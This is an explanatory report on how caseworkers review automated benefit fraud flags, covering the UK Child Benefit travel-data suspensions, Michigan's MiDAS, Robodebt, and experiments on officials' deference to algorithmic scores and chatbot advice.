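# Human Review of Automated Benefit Fraud Flags: Withheld Reasons, Random Claim Reviews and Overreliance

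## What is an automated fraud flag, and what is the caseworker meant to add?

An automated fraud flag is a signal from a computer system that somebody should check a benefit claim for fraud or error. Welfare agencies use flags because they pay far more people than their staff could examine closely, and because the sums are large. In the United Kingdom, the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (14 May 2026) gives the latest overpayment rate as 3.2% across all benefits, or £9.9 billion. For Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, the rate is 8.5%. These figures include both fraud, where a claimant deceived the agency, and error, which covers honest mistakes, including the agency's own, such as an official typing in a wage wrongly.

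A flag refers a claim to a caseworker, the official who reviews it and decides, or advises, whether the agency pays. The flag rarely settles the claim by itself. Most agencies present the caseworker as the safeguard because a person, not a computer, makes the final decision. The safeguard's value depends on whether the caseworker can learn anything that isn't already in the system's data, and can act on it.

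### From application to decision

Suppose a woman applies for help with her rent and living costs. She declares wages from a part-time cleaning job, uploads a payslip and a tenancy agreement, and gives the details of a bank account she opened two months ago. Before the agency pays her, software uses these details to calculate a risk score, an estimate of how likely the claim is to be fraudulent or wrong. If the score is above a threshold the agency has chosen, the claim joins a queue for review, and the agency may hold her money until somebody has looked at it. Otherwise, the claim moves on towards payment.

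The choice of threshold depends on staffing as well as statistics. A lower threshold puts more of the fraud in the review queue, but also many more honest people. *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, advises departments to weigh the number of reviewers and their speed against the tool's false positives (correct claims that it flags) and false negatives (incorrect claims that it does not flag).

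The caseworker then opens the file and reads the evidence, and may ask for more or phone the claimant. The caseworker then pays the claim, corrects it, refuses it or passes it to fraud investigators. This often happens long after the first payment. Of the 14 public-sector tools the National Audit Office described, 11 search only for wrong payments that have already gone out.

### Where referrals come from

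Data matching, the oldest kind of flag, is probably the easiest to understand. An agency compares its own records with another body's and looks for discrepancies. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) receives earnings data from the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), and gets an alert when a person on Carer's Allowance may have earned more than the benefit permits. A match gives the caseworker something definite to check, but it can mislead because the other body collected its data for its own purposes. Airline records, for example, show that a person meant to travel but don't prove that the person left.

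With fixed rules, by contrast, officials write down conditions and the software flags every claim that meets them. DWP selects claims this way for Targeted Case Review, a large programme that rechecks existing Universal Credit claims. Anyone with access to a rule can read and dispute it. This ought to make rules the safest basis for a flag, but it can also lead people to trust them too much. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical failure of Avola, a rule-based tool that supports Dutch benefits caseworkers. In this scenario, a check against official records goes wrong, the caseworker misses the error because the tool seems merely to apply the law, and an eligible person loses a benefit.

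Developers train a machine-learning model on past claims whose outcomes the agency knows, instead of writing its conditions by hand, and the model scores new claims by their resemblance to the bad ones. DWP runs such a model on requests for Universal Credit advances, and it also scores every Housing Benefit recipient and sends councils lists of people to review, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated reviews in the US food assistance programme SNAP with a model that used household size, income, housing costs and similar facts. The model can rank cases, but it does not show the reviewer where the error is, and a case near the top may contain no error. The simulation also tested a language model that reads the documents and points to a specific inconsistency, which gives the reviewer a place to start.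 However, reading the file will not reveal wages from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

Finally, an agency can pick claims by chance. Each month US states draw a random sample of SNAP households, and auditors re-examine their files and interview them again. DWP adds some randomly chosen claims to Targeted Case Review to see whether new types of error are appearing. A random referral is not a flag and carries no suspicion. When caseworkers review randomly chosen claims alongside flagged ones, the random ones serve as random control claims, which help assess both the system and the people who review its output.

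### What a referral costs an honest claimant

An honest person whose claim goes to review will often get the money in the end, but getting it takes work. In Targeted Case Review, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the claimant receives a message asking for evidence, has two weeks to supply it, and then answers questions in a telephone interview. DWP can suspend the payments of anyone who misses the deadline.

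Some reviews are gentler than this and some are much harsher. For requests for advances, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports a median delay of one day when a caseworker approves a request that the model had referred. The median doesn't show the longest waits, which matter because people ask for an advance when they cannot wait. As a harsher example, the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC immediately stopped Child Benefit for parents when travel data suggested they had left the country, and sent some of them a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

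Agencies have a reasonable argument for using flags. If DWP instead asked every applicant to prove everything before it paid anyone, it would burden all honest claimants to spare a few from being singled out. Flags place the burden on fewer people, and whether that is a good trade depends on how accurately they pick out fraudulent claims, which can be calculated.

### A worked example

A hypothetical agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its system flags 5,000 claims, and 300 of those are fraudulent. We assume for now that a review always correctly determines whether a claim is fraudulent.

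| | Fraudulent | Honest | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 4,700 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,700 | 93,300 | 95,000 |
| All claims | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all claims that are fraudulent or wrong, which here is 2,000 out of 100,000, or 2%. The hit rate is the share of reviewed claims that the review finds to be fraudulent or wrong. If caseworkers review all the flagged claims and no others, the hit rate is 300 out of 5,000, or 6%. Lift is the hit rate among flagged claims divided by the base rate, so here it is 6% divided by 2%, or 3. Recall is the share of all fraudulent or wrong claims that the system flags, which here is 300 out of 2,000, or 15%.

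Recall equals lift multiplied by the share of claims flagged. A system with a lift of 3 that flags 5% of claims can therefore catch at most 15% of the fraud (3 × 5%), however good the caseworkers are.

The agency can truthfully advertise a system three times better than chance, although 94% of the people it flags are honest and it misses 1,700 fraudulent claims. When fraud is rare, even a useful system flags mostly innocent people, so a caseworker who knows nothing else about a flagged file should expect to find nothing wrong.

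A flag raises the chance that a claim is fraudulent from 2 in 100 to 6 in 100. The caseworker's job is to separate the 300 flagged claims that are fraudulent from the 4,700 that are not.

Lift is harder to calculate from real figures. In 2024-25 Targeted Case Review had a hit rate of 20%, while DWP's random sample of claims for its annual statistics found 24% to be incorrect. The random sample counted any payment that was wrong by 10p or more, but the reviews were meant to find larger errors, so DWP told the National Audit Office that the two rates are hard to compare. That seems fair, and it means that dividing one by the other, which gives about 0.8, doesn't show that the programme did worse than random selection. The published numbers aren't enough to work out its lift. Shares of spending also need to be kept separate from shares of claims. HMRC estimates fraud and error in Child Benefit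 at 2.0%, which looks the same as the base rate above but is a share of spending.

### One caseworker, one file

The payslip of the woman with the cleaning job matches her employer's tax records. Her tenancy agreement is in order, except that the landlord shares her surname. He may be an uncle who charges real rent, or the tenancy may be a sham, and a phone call would probably settle it. Her file reaches the caseworker with a high risk score.

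Automation bias is undue reliance on automated advice, even when other evidence contradicts it. Here the caseworker reads the documents and finds nothing that would have held up an unflagged claim, but refuses this one because they assume the system detected something. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) divides automation bias into two classes of error. The first is acting on bad advice, as in this refusal. The second is failing to act because no advice came, as when the same caseworker accepts a forged payslip because the claim had no flag. Complex tasks and time pressure, both common in a benefits office with a backlog, make overreliance worse. Overreliance is not inevitable, though. The same paper also describes algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to disregard advice that is more accurate than one's own judgement.

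Confirmation bias means seeking or reading evidence so that it supports what one already suspects. The caseworker with this bias still puts in effort. He asks for six months of bank statements, but he treats the shared surname as proof of a sham and never rings the landlord. He would do the same after an anonymous tip, because the suspicion can come from any source.

Now suppose that the claimant has a foreign surname and the caseworker believes migrants invent tenancies. He upholds the flag, but he would have overruled it and paid the claim if the same score had been attached to a local surname. This is selective adherence, which means following automated advice mainly when it agrees with one's own beliefs or stereotypes. It is harder to detect than plain deference, because a caseworker who overrules half of his flags seems to be judging independently until someone compares whose claims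 he paid.

The distinction matters because removing the score from the file affects each bias differently. It leaves much less room for automation bias. Confirmation bias can persist if the caseworker sees any other hint of suspicion, including the fact that the file came from the fraud queue, and prejudice about surnames can still affect the decision because the surname remains visible.

### What a review needs

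The law has its own tests of human involvement, but in ordinary terms a review is meaningful when the caseworker could reach a different answer from the system's and would be right to do so. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the explanation that people often rubber-stamp an algorithm's output because they lack the time, context or skills to decide the individual case properly. Caseworkers also need the authority to disagree with the system.

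Context here mainly means information that the system did not use. A caseworker who looks only at the fields that produced the score can only repeat the calculation, less consistently, so calling the claimant's landlord is more useful than rereading the application form.

The time spent on each review varies widely. Agents in Targeted Case Review each completed about one case a day in 2024-25. In a US case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced staff spent under five minutes on each SNAP case, checking only income. Reviewing the 5,000 flags in the example would take one person roughly 21 years at the slower pace and about 11 weeks at the faster one. An agency that budgets for the faster pace leaves caseworkers no time for checks such as phoning landlords.

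A competent caseworker knows the benefit rules and has some understanding of how the flag arises and how it goes wrong. In the example, a high score means a 6 in 100 chance of fraud, so a caseworker who takes it to mean "probably a fraudster" will misjudge many files.

Authority is easiest to overlook because it is seldom shown on the screen. Some reviewers formally lack it. The contractor TP had around 2,600 agents carrying out Targeted Case Reviews by January 2025, and they must hand any decision about entitlement to DWP staff. Other reviewers have authority on paper but risk blame for using it. If a caseworker clears a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, their name is on the file, whereas following the computer spreads the blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second. This fits because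 targets, staffing and the handling of mistakes determine whether disagreement is a normal part of the job.

### What can fail

The caseworker may defer to every flag. In the example, 5,000 flags would then lead to 5,000 refusals, 4,700 of them wrong. The agency would still record a hit rate of 100% if it counted a claim as fraudulent whenever a caseworker refused it. The Department for Work and Pensions counts this way for its advances model, treating a referral as correct when a human then denied payment.

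The caseworker may instead look only for evidence that confirms the flag. People with irregular wages, informal tenancies and gaps in their paperwork are most likely to suffer, since a caseworker looking for problems can always find something in their files. Suppose caseworkers find grounds to refuse all 300 fraudulent claims and one in ten of the honest flagged ones. They would wrongly refuse 470 honest claims, more than the number of real frauds, but the system would appear to have improved because its recorded hit rate would rise from 6% to 15.4%.

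The last failure is that nobody may know what the system misses, even if every caseworker is perfect. The 1,700 unflagged frauds appear in the table only because the example stipulates them. An agency that reviews only flagged claims learns the outcomes of 5,000 claims but not of the other 95,000, so it can work out its hit rate but not its base rate, recall or lift. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because true outcomes are known only for the claims somebody chose to check. In the Public Accounts Committee's earlier *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), published in January, DWP put fraud in Universal Credit advances for 2024-25 at between nothing and £60 million, with no formal programme of random enquiries to measure it more precisely.

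## What happens when the human check is weakened or removed?

In 2024 HMRC piloted a way of finding parents who had moved abroad but kept receiving Child Benefit. In 2025 it expanded the exercise, moved one check from the start of the process to the end, and suspended payments to about 14,000 families who were entitled to them. The National Audit Office later traced who made each change and why. Michigan's unemployment agency is a useful comparison because it reviewed its own fraud findings and reported separately on those made by computer alone and those a person had also handled.

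### The pilot

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so HMRC depends on people to report that they have left the country. For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office found 4,262 people whom airline records showed as absent for 12 weeks or more, and advised HMRC that the records alone could not establish where anyone lived.

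Experienced compliance staff therefore looked these people up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll system through which UK employers report wages and deduct tax. Someone who kept earning a UK wage while supposedly abroad has probably not emigrated. The check takes some judgement, because a PAYE record may be for a pension, which people can draw from anywhere, and a company director can stay on a British payroll while living in Spain.

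The staff removed 527 people this way, 12% of the matches, before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, immediately suspending each claimant's payments and asking for proof of residence. It found 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took the higher rate as support for suspending payments before asking for evidence. But HMRC measured that rate after experienced staff had removed the people with UK jobs, and 39% of those it suspended were still entitled to the money.

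### What changed in 2025

A team of 15 investigators produced the early results, and the new team would have more than 200 people, according to the UK government's *Child Benefit action to save 350 million from claimants abroad*. HMRC planned to use tax credits staff, who knew compliance work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff, analysts and policy officials removed the payroll check from the start of the process and left it until the end of the enquiry, because HMRC considered it too complicated for inexperienced staff.

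HMRC's first public explanations did not mention any of this. HM Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a minister's written answer, said that HMRC had left the check out of about 23,500 enquiries "to streamline the process". In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave much the same reason, and the committee's chair said she still did not understand the decision. HMRC told the auditors that the main reason was staffing. This is compatible with the public explanation but far more informative.

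The rollout also accidentally checked for absences over five years, while the pilot had checked only the previous 12 months. HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun, and some parents came under suspicion for time abroad before their child was born.

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making and that its staff made each suspension manually, following guidance. So a person was still involved, but a temporary worker reviewing a travel match without a payroll record had little basis for disagreeing with the match.

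Nobody could have spotted some of the errors from flight data. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never flew because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. If the parent who claimed the benefit was on a UK payroll, checking PAYE records would probably have cleared the claim.

People in Northern Ireland often fly out of a local airport and come home through Dublin and over the land border, so the Home Office had no record of their return. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants there, and 744 (90%) were eligible. HMRC had little warning from the pilot, which probably included only about 140 Northern Ireland cases, as PublicTechnology reported from the committee hearing.

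HMRC was slow to notice the problem. It counted ineligible claims and losses prevented but did not directly measure how claimants were faring, so it learned of the problem mainly from their phone calls. It recognised around the middle of October that it had to act. By then it was opening enquiries at more than ten times the August rate, and it opened about 9,800 more in the two weeks from 13 October.

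### Why 54% and 38% are hard to compare

The pilot's 61% is a share of enquiries opened, so it excludes everyone the payroll (PAYE) check had already cleared. The rollout's enquiries included such people. To make the two comparable, the National Audit Office counted every match that HMRC investigated, including those cleared through PAYE. The last two rows below are derived from its figures.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
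|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Claimants suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspended claimants found eligible | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |

(The payroll check's share of the pilot is 13% here and 12% above because the table leaves out 79 matches that HMRC dropped for other reasons, such as the claimant having died.)

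The fall from 54% to 38% can't quite be blamed on the missing check. Both percentages include the people whom the payroll check cleared, whenever it took place, and moving the check doesn't change how many of the matched people live in Britain.

Something else must account for the fall, and there are several possible explanations. Once the complaints began, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents, and it thinks this explains the difference. The late payroll check was also simplified and favoured the claimant. The longer search window may have brought in more people who had been away for a few months and come back. If HMRC is right about the phone calls, the rollout cleared some people whom the pilot would have refused. Some may have been living abroad and others may have been honest parents who would have struggled to find the paperwork, but the figures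 don't distinguish between the two groups.

The 38% is also uncertain because HMRC ends the benefit of people who never reply and counts them as ineligible. Most have presumably left the country, but a few will have missed a letter. The Detail reports that claimants in the pilot later won appeals against about 14% of the findings of ineligibility.

The number of people suspended is a better measure of the harm from moving the check. HMRC stopped payments to 5,327 people and later cleared them using payroll records it already held. The original, stricter check might have cleared fewer people. At the pilot's rate, it would have spared about 3,000 from suspension.

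### Why 71% became 59%

In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, or 71%, had been eligible and had their payments restored by the end of December. News reports repeated the figure widely. The audit, using data from April, put the share at 59%.

The number of people HMRC had confirmed as eligible fell by almost 3,000, mainly because of a counting error. Timing alone cannot explain the fall, because the number should rise as HMRC closes more cases. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter that Marks sent in March, explains that HMRC had wrongly included cases it had assessed for risk but never opened. In another letter in September, Marks (2026) gave corrected monthly figures, with about 12,800 people confirmed eligible by December, so the January figure was too high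 by more than 4,000.

Early results understated the share of cases that were ineligible. On the corrected figures, 8% of the cases HMRC had closed by December were ineligible, rising to 41% by February. The share rose because parents who need the money phone and send their papers quickly, while people who have left the country mostly don't answer, and HMRC closes their cases only when the deadlines run out. By late July, HMRC had found about 9,300 people ineligible, or 39%, and estimated the savings at around £60 million.

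### The second rollout

HMRC restarted its enquiries in March 2026 and restored the payroll check as the first step. It excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. It also added ferry and Channel Tunnel records so that people who flew out and returned by sea would no longer appear to have emigrated. At first it opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how each one was handled.

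HMRC also stopped suspending payments at the outset. Claimants now have at least a month to send evidence while their payments continue. HMRC suspends payments only if the claimant doesn't reply, and then allows another month before it decides.

This last change probably protects more people than the payroll check does. In the first rollout, HMRC confirmed 8,829 people as eligible without the payroll check and cleared 5,327 with it. PAYE does not cover self-employed parents, so the month's grace is their main safeguard. The Detail reports that the payroll check will not help people living on benefits either.

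By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout and concludes that the exercise still finds a significant number of ineligible claims. This comparison has the same flaw as the one between the pilot's 61% and the rollout's 38%, because the new figure excludes people already cleared by the payroll check and the old one includes them. Without them, the first rollout's rate was about 51% (9,010 out of 17,839). This is approximate because, as Tomlinson (2026) said in another ministerial answer, *Child Benefit*, HMRC could not completely separate the people cleared through PAYE from those who had sent evidence. The new rate may also rise as HMRC closes the cases of people who have not replied. The second rollout has improved how HMRC treats eligible claimants, but so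 far there is little sign that it is much better at picking out ineligible people among those the payroll check does not clear.

Marks expects the gentler process to save less than the original £350 million estimate. HMRC is again considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference, this time with a safeguard for absences that came before the claim.

### Michigan: no check, and a nominal one

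From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to identify fraud and impose penalties. The system handled many cases without staff involvement and flagged others before referring them to an investigator.

The figure people usually quote is that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. It comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which reported on an early review of some of the cases. The final count is in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and covers 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed:

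| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. The agency had still made a serious error, because it had punished people for fraud based on an overpayment.

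In the second row, a person was involved at some stage of every case, so an agency could truthfully have described the process as "subject to human review." The state still withdrew nearly half of the findings, roughly 9,900.

The 44% measures how often a finding was unsound after a person had reviewed it. The gap between 85% and 44% can't be taken as the effect of adding an investigator, because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, and those it sent to investigators may have been stronger or weaker to begin with. The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it left out any unsound cases that investigators caught and dropped.

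Part of the reason is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. If a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight, her wages average $500 a week over the 13 weeks. She therefore seems to have been working in the weeks when she truthfully reported no pay.

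An investigator who looks at the same quarterly total will get the same $500. To find the mistake, the investigator needs a week-by-week breakdown from the employer, and the agency admitted that it was often hard to persuade employers to provide one. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging.

Other errors were easier to find. In 15% of the reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 5%, about 340 cases, there had been no overpayment, which makes fraud impossible under the agency's rules. Someone with time to read the file should have caught those. The state's figures do not show whether the investigators were too busy, too poorly trained or too trusting of the computer. Experiments on deference can test more directly whether people trust the computer too much. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal raises another possibility, that officials may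 not know why the system flagged a family.

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts from averaged income, largely without the human check used before it. Previously, when tax records showed more income than a person had reported to the welfare agency, staff treated the difference as a reason to investigate and could ask the employer for payslips. From 2015, the system instead divided annual income evenly across fortnights and left the claimant to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The change removed the only step that could establish when a person had earned the money, which is what their entitlement depended on. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$720 million.

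### How an agency loses a check

The arithmetic or the matching was crude in all three countries. HMRC compared claimants with flight records in 2024 and again in 2025, using much the same technology, but the results for claimants were far worse the second time. The longer search window caused some of the harm, and most of the rest came from decisions about who would do the work and when.

The staffing decision came first and led to the others. HMRC had a first-year target of about 20,500 ineligible claims and too few people who could read a payroll record properly. It gave up the check to maintain the number of enquiries. It could instead have kept the check and opened fewer enquiries, as it eventually did in March 2026.

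After the check was moved to the end of the process, HMRC stopped claimants' payments before carrying it out, so the check could end a wrongful suspension but no longer prevent one. Marks told the committee that the people responsible had expected no material effect, probably because every claimant would still get the check before a final decision. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long, on average, people waited to get their payments back.

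The pilot also suspended payments immediately, but only after a payroll check. The policy affected 1,411 entitled people and attracted little attention. Without the check, the same policy affected ten times as many, partly because the exercise was much larger. An agency that reviews each step separately might find nothing wrong with either, since suspending quickly is defensible when the cases are strong and checking late is defensible when payments continue in the meantime.

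Nobody at HMRC had the job of looking at the two together. No single senior official was in charge of the exercise, and an internal audit found that staff had made the key decisions at too low a level, without a formal risk assessment. The cross-government board that approved the wider rollout had seen the pilot's results, but its remit was the data sharing, and HMRC did not tell the board that it had already decided to run the enquiries differently from the pilot.

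Appeals are a weak substitute for a check before the decision. In Michigan, claimants had settled 4,955 fraud cases through appeals by the time of the review, while another 62,784 cases were never appealed. Appeals therefore settled about 7% of these cases, although most of the system's fraud findings were not upheld when re-examined.

HMRC's repair suggests that the original problem was easier to solve than it had seemed. On 29 October 2025, HMRC decided to bring back the payroll check. It wrote a simpler version, trained the new staff to use it, and finished checking all the open cases by 14 November, about two weeks later. The simpler check was less thorough and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt, so it will have let some ineligible people through.

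## How far do public officials defer to automated advice?

Michigan's review could not show whether its investigators had trusted the computer too much. An experiment can test this, because the researchers choose the advice and know when it is wrong. In most experiments, officials and other professionals don't follow automated advice blindly. However, wrong advice leads people to make some mistakes they would not have made alone, and biased advice can change who benefits even when people seem to pay it little attention.

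### Three Dutch experiments

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) asked people to imagine sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school and having to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. About half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate.

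One teacher scored 4 and the others scored 6 and 8, but the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation. Anyone who dismissed that teacher had therefore followed the score over the written evidence. If people defer more to algorithms than to other sources, more of them should dismiss that teacher when they think an algorithm produced the score.

The first two experiments tested members of the public, who can serve as volunteers on Dutch school boards. The third tested civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other bodies.

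| Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the experts | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |

(An odds ratio above 1 means that people followed the algorithm more than the experts. If the interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference.)

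Neither group of citizens treated the algorithm significantly differently from the experts. With the two groups combined, the figures were 11.1% and 10.5%. The combined sample was large enough to detect a gap of about five percentage points, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the experts, the opposite of what would be expected from automation bias.

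Fewer than one participant in eight followed the score, whoever had produced it. Some of the overrides may reflect a general distrust of scores rather than good judgement, because a participant who believed the 95% figure had a decent reason to prefer the score to a few lines from a personnel officer. The task also made disagreement easy, because the contrary evidence was beside the score in the same table. A caseworker with a flagged claim often has to find that evidence, for instance by ringing the landlord. The experiments show that people use contrary evidence when they are given it, but not that they would look for it.

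In their second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name and others saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% of the citizens followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The civil servants followed it less often when she had the Moroccan name (5.0%) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3%).

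The result for citizens is fairly weak. It is significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.042) but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the gap came from people who thought human experts had produced the score. Of these, 12.9% followed it against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% against the Dutch one. Among those who thought it came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Chance could explain the difference between these two gaps, so the experiment doesn't show that algorithms make people less prejudiced. But it is only weak evidence that people follow algorithms in particular when the advice suits their stereotypes.

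### Did a scandal change the civil servants' answers?

The civil servants took part between 2 and 22 February 2021, shortly after the Dutch government resigned in mid-January over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to select applications that staff then reviewed by hand. The authority wrongly accused many families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros.

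Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that the scandal made civil servants warier of algorithms and more alert to discrimination. They have some evidence for the greater wariness. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, a difference that chance could explain. The remaining civil servants must therefore have followed the algorithm only 3% or 4% of the time. This would be expected if the news had put people off algorithms, although people who follow such news may have been more sceptical to begin with.

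The evidence for the second effect is weaker. Civil servants were gentler on the Moroccan-Dutch teacher whether the score came from an algorithm or from experts. They may have become more sensitive to discrimination, but they may just as easily have given the answer that made them look good, especially since a government-owned research programme ran the panel. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this less likely, but their data can't rule it out. Unlike the second experiment, the third also had no attention check, and its lowest-scoring teacher always had the most favourable written evaluation, which makes following the score harder to justify.

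There is no survey of civil servants from before the scandal, so it is hard to tell whether the absence of selective adherence in February 2021 reflects a lasting trait of civil servants, a few weeks of unusual caution, or respondents giving answers they thought were socially acceptable.

The scandal is a reason not to be too reassured by the survey. Human reviewers had checked the flagged applications, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

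### Child protection staff and wrong scores

Officials handling real cases have occasionally received wrong scores by accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines one such accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. A software fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the screeners saw scores that were too high or too low, though most of the errors were small. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

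The system labelled the cases at greatest risk "mandatory", although a screener could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases with this label but only 57% of those that had received it by mistake, compared with about 45% of all calls. Investigating the mislabelled cases was not necessarily wrong, because many of these families may have had correct scores just below the threshold.

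Screeners were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigating the underestimated families was usually justified, since investigators opened a case for more than half of those they visited, compared with only 15% of the others.

When a score was too high, screeners mostly treated the family as though the score were correct, except at the very top of the scale. In benefit fraud, a score that is too high is the error that harms an honest claimant. The difference may come from the evidence available. A caller can describe something alarming that the score has missed, but a phone call rarely proves that a child is safe, just as a claimant's file rarely proves that she has no second job.

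The screeners could still look up the original records, which showed the missing history correctly, and they had learned to read those records before the county introduced a score. Staff who start work after a tool is introduced may never learn to do this. The researchers could not test which of these conditions mattered because they were analysing past decisions.

Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose families were reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from home.

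The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could, but they did not follow it mechanically. Access to the score did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children or change the total number of investigations. Yet the children seemed to benefit. A combined measure of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations compared with the control group (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.068).

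Notes from the meetings suggest how this happened. The score mainly summarised a family's past contact with child protection and did not consider the new allegation. Because the teams already had this summary, they seem to have focused more on the allegation and on what had changed at home. If the county had judged the tool by how often staff agreed with it, it would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

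Allegheny's score had a more direct effect. Among cases that met its threshold for a mandatory investigation, screeners investigated 58% before the score was introduced and 71% afterwards. One plausible reason for the difference is that Allegheny's screeners, unlike the Colorado teams, needed permission to disagree. The counties differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that rule.

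### Advisers who saw wrong answers

The best recent evidence from benefits work concerns people who help applicants but do not decide claims. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits a 45-question multiple-choice test on the rules of US food assistance (SNAP). The caseworkers, called "advisers" here because they advise clients on applying, had about four years' experience on average.

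A control group of 31 advisers worked without suggestions. The other 94 saw a suggested answer from a simulated chatbot beside each question. The researchers had written all the suggestions beforehand so they could control how many were correct.

| Share of suggestions that were correct | Advisers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

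On average, even the worst chatbot helped a little. But wrong suggestions did a lot of harm, cutting the advisers' accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that the control group most often answered correctly. This is strong automation bias, since similar advisers could usually answer these questions without help.

The advisers also ignored good advice. On the hardest questions, the control group got 22% right, while advisers with a chatbot that was always correct got 65% right. Advisers with the chatbot therefore got more than a third of these questions wrong even though the correct answer was on the screen. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau", because beyond some point people's accuracy rises more slowly than the tool's.

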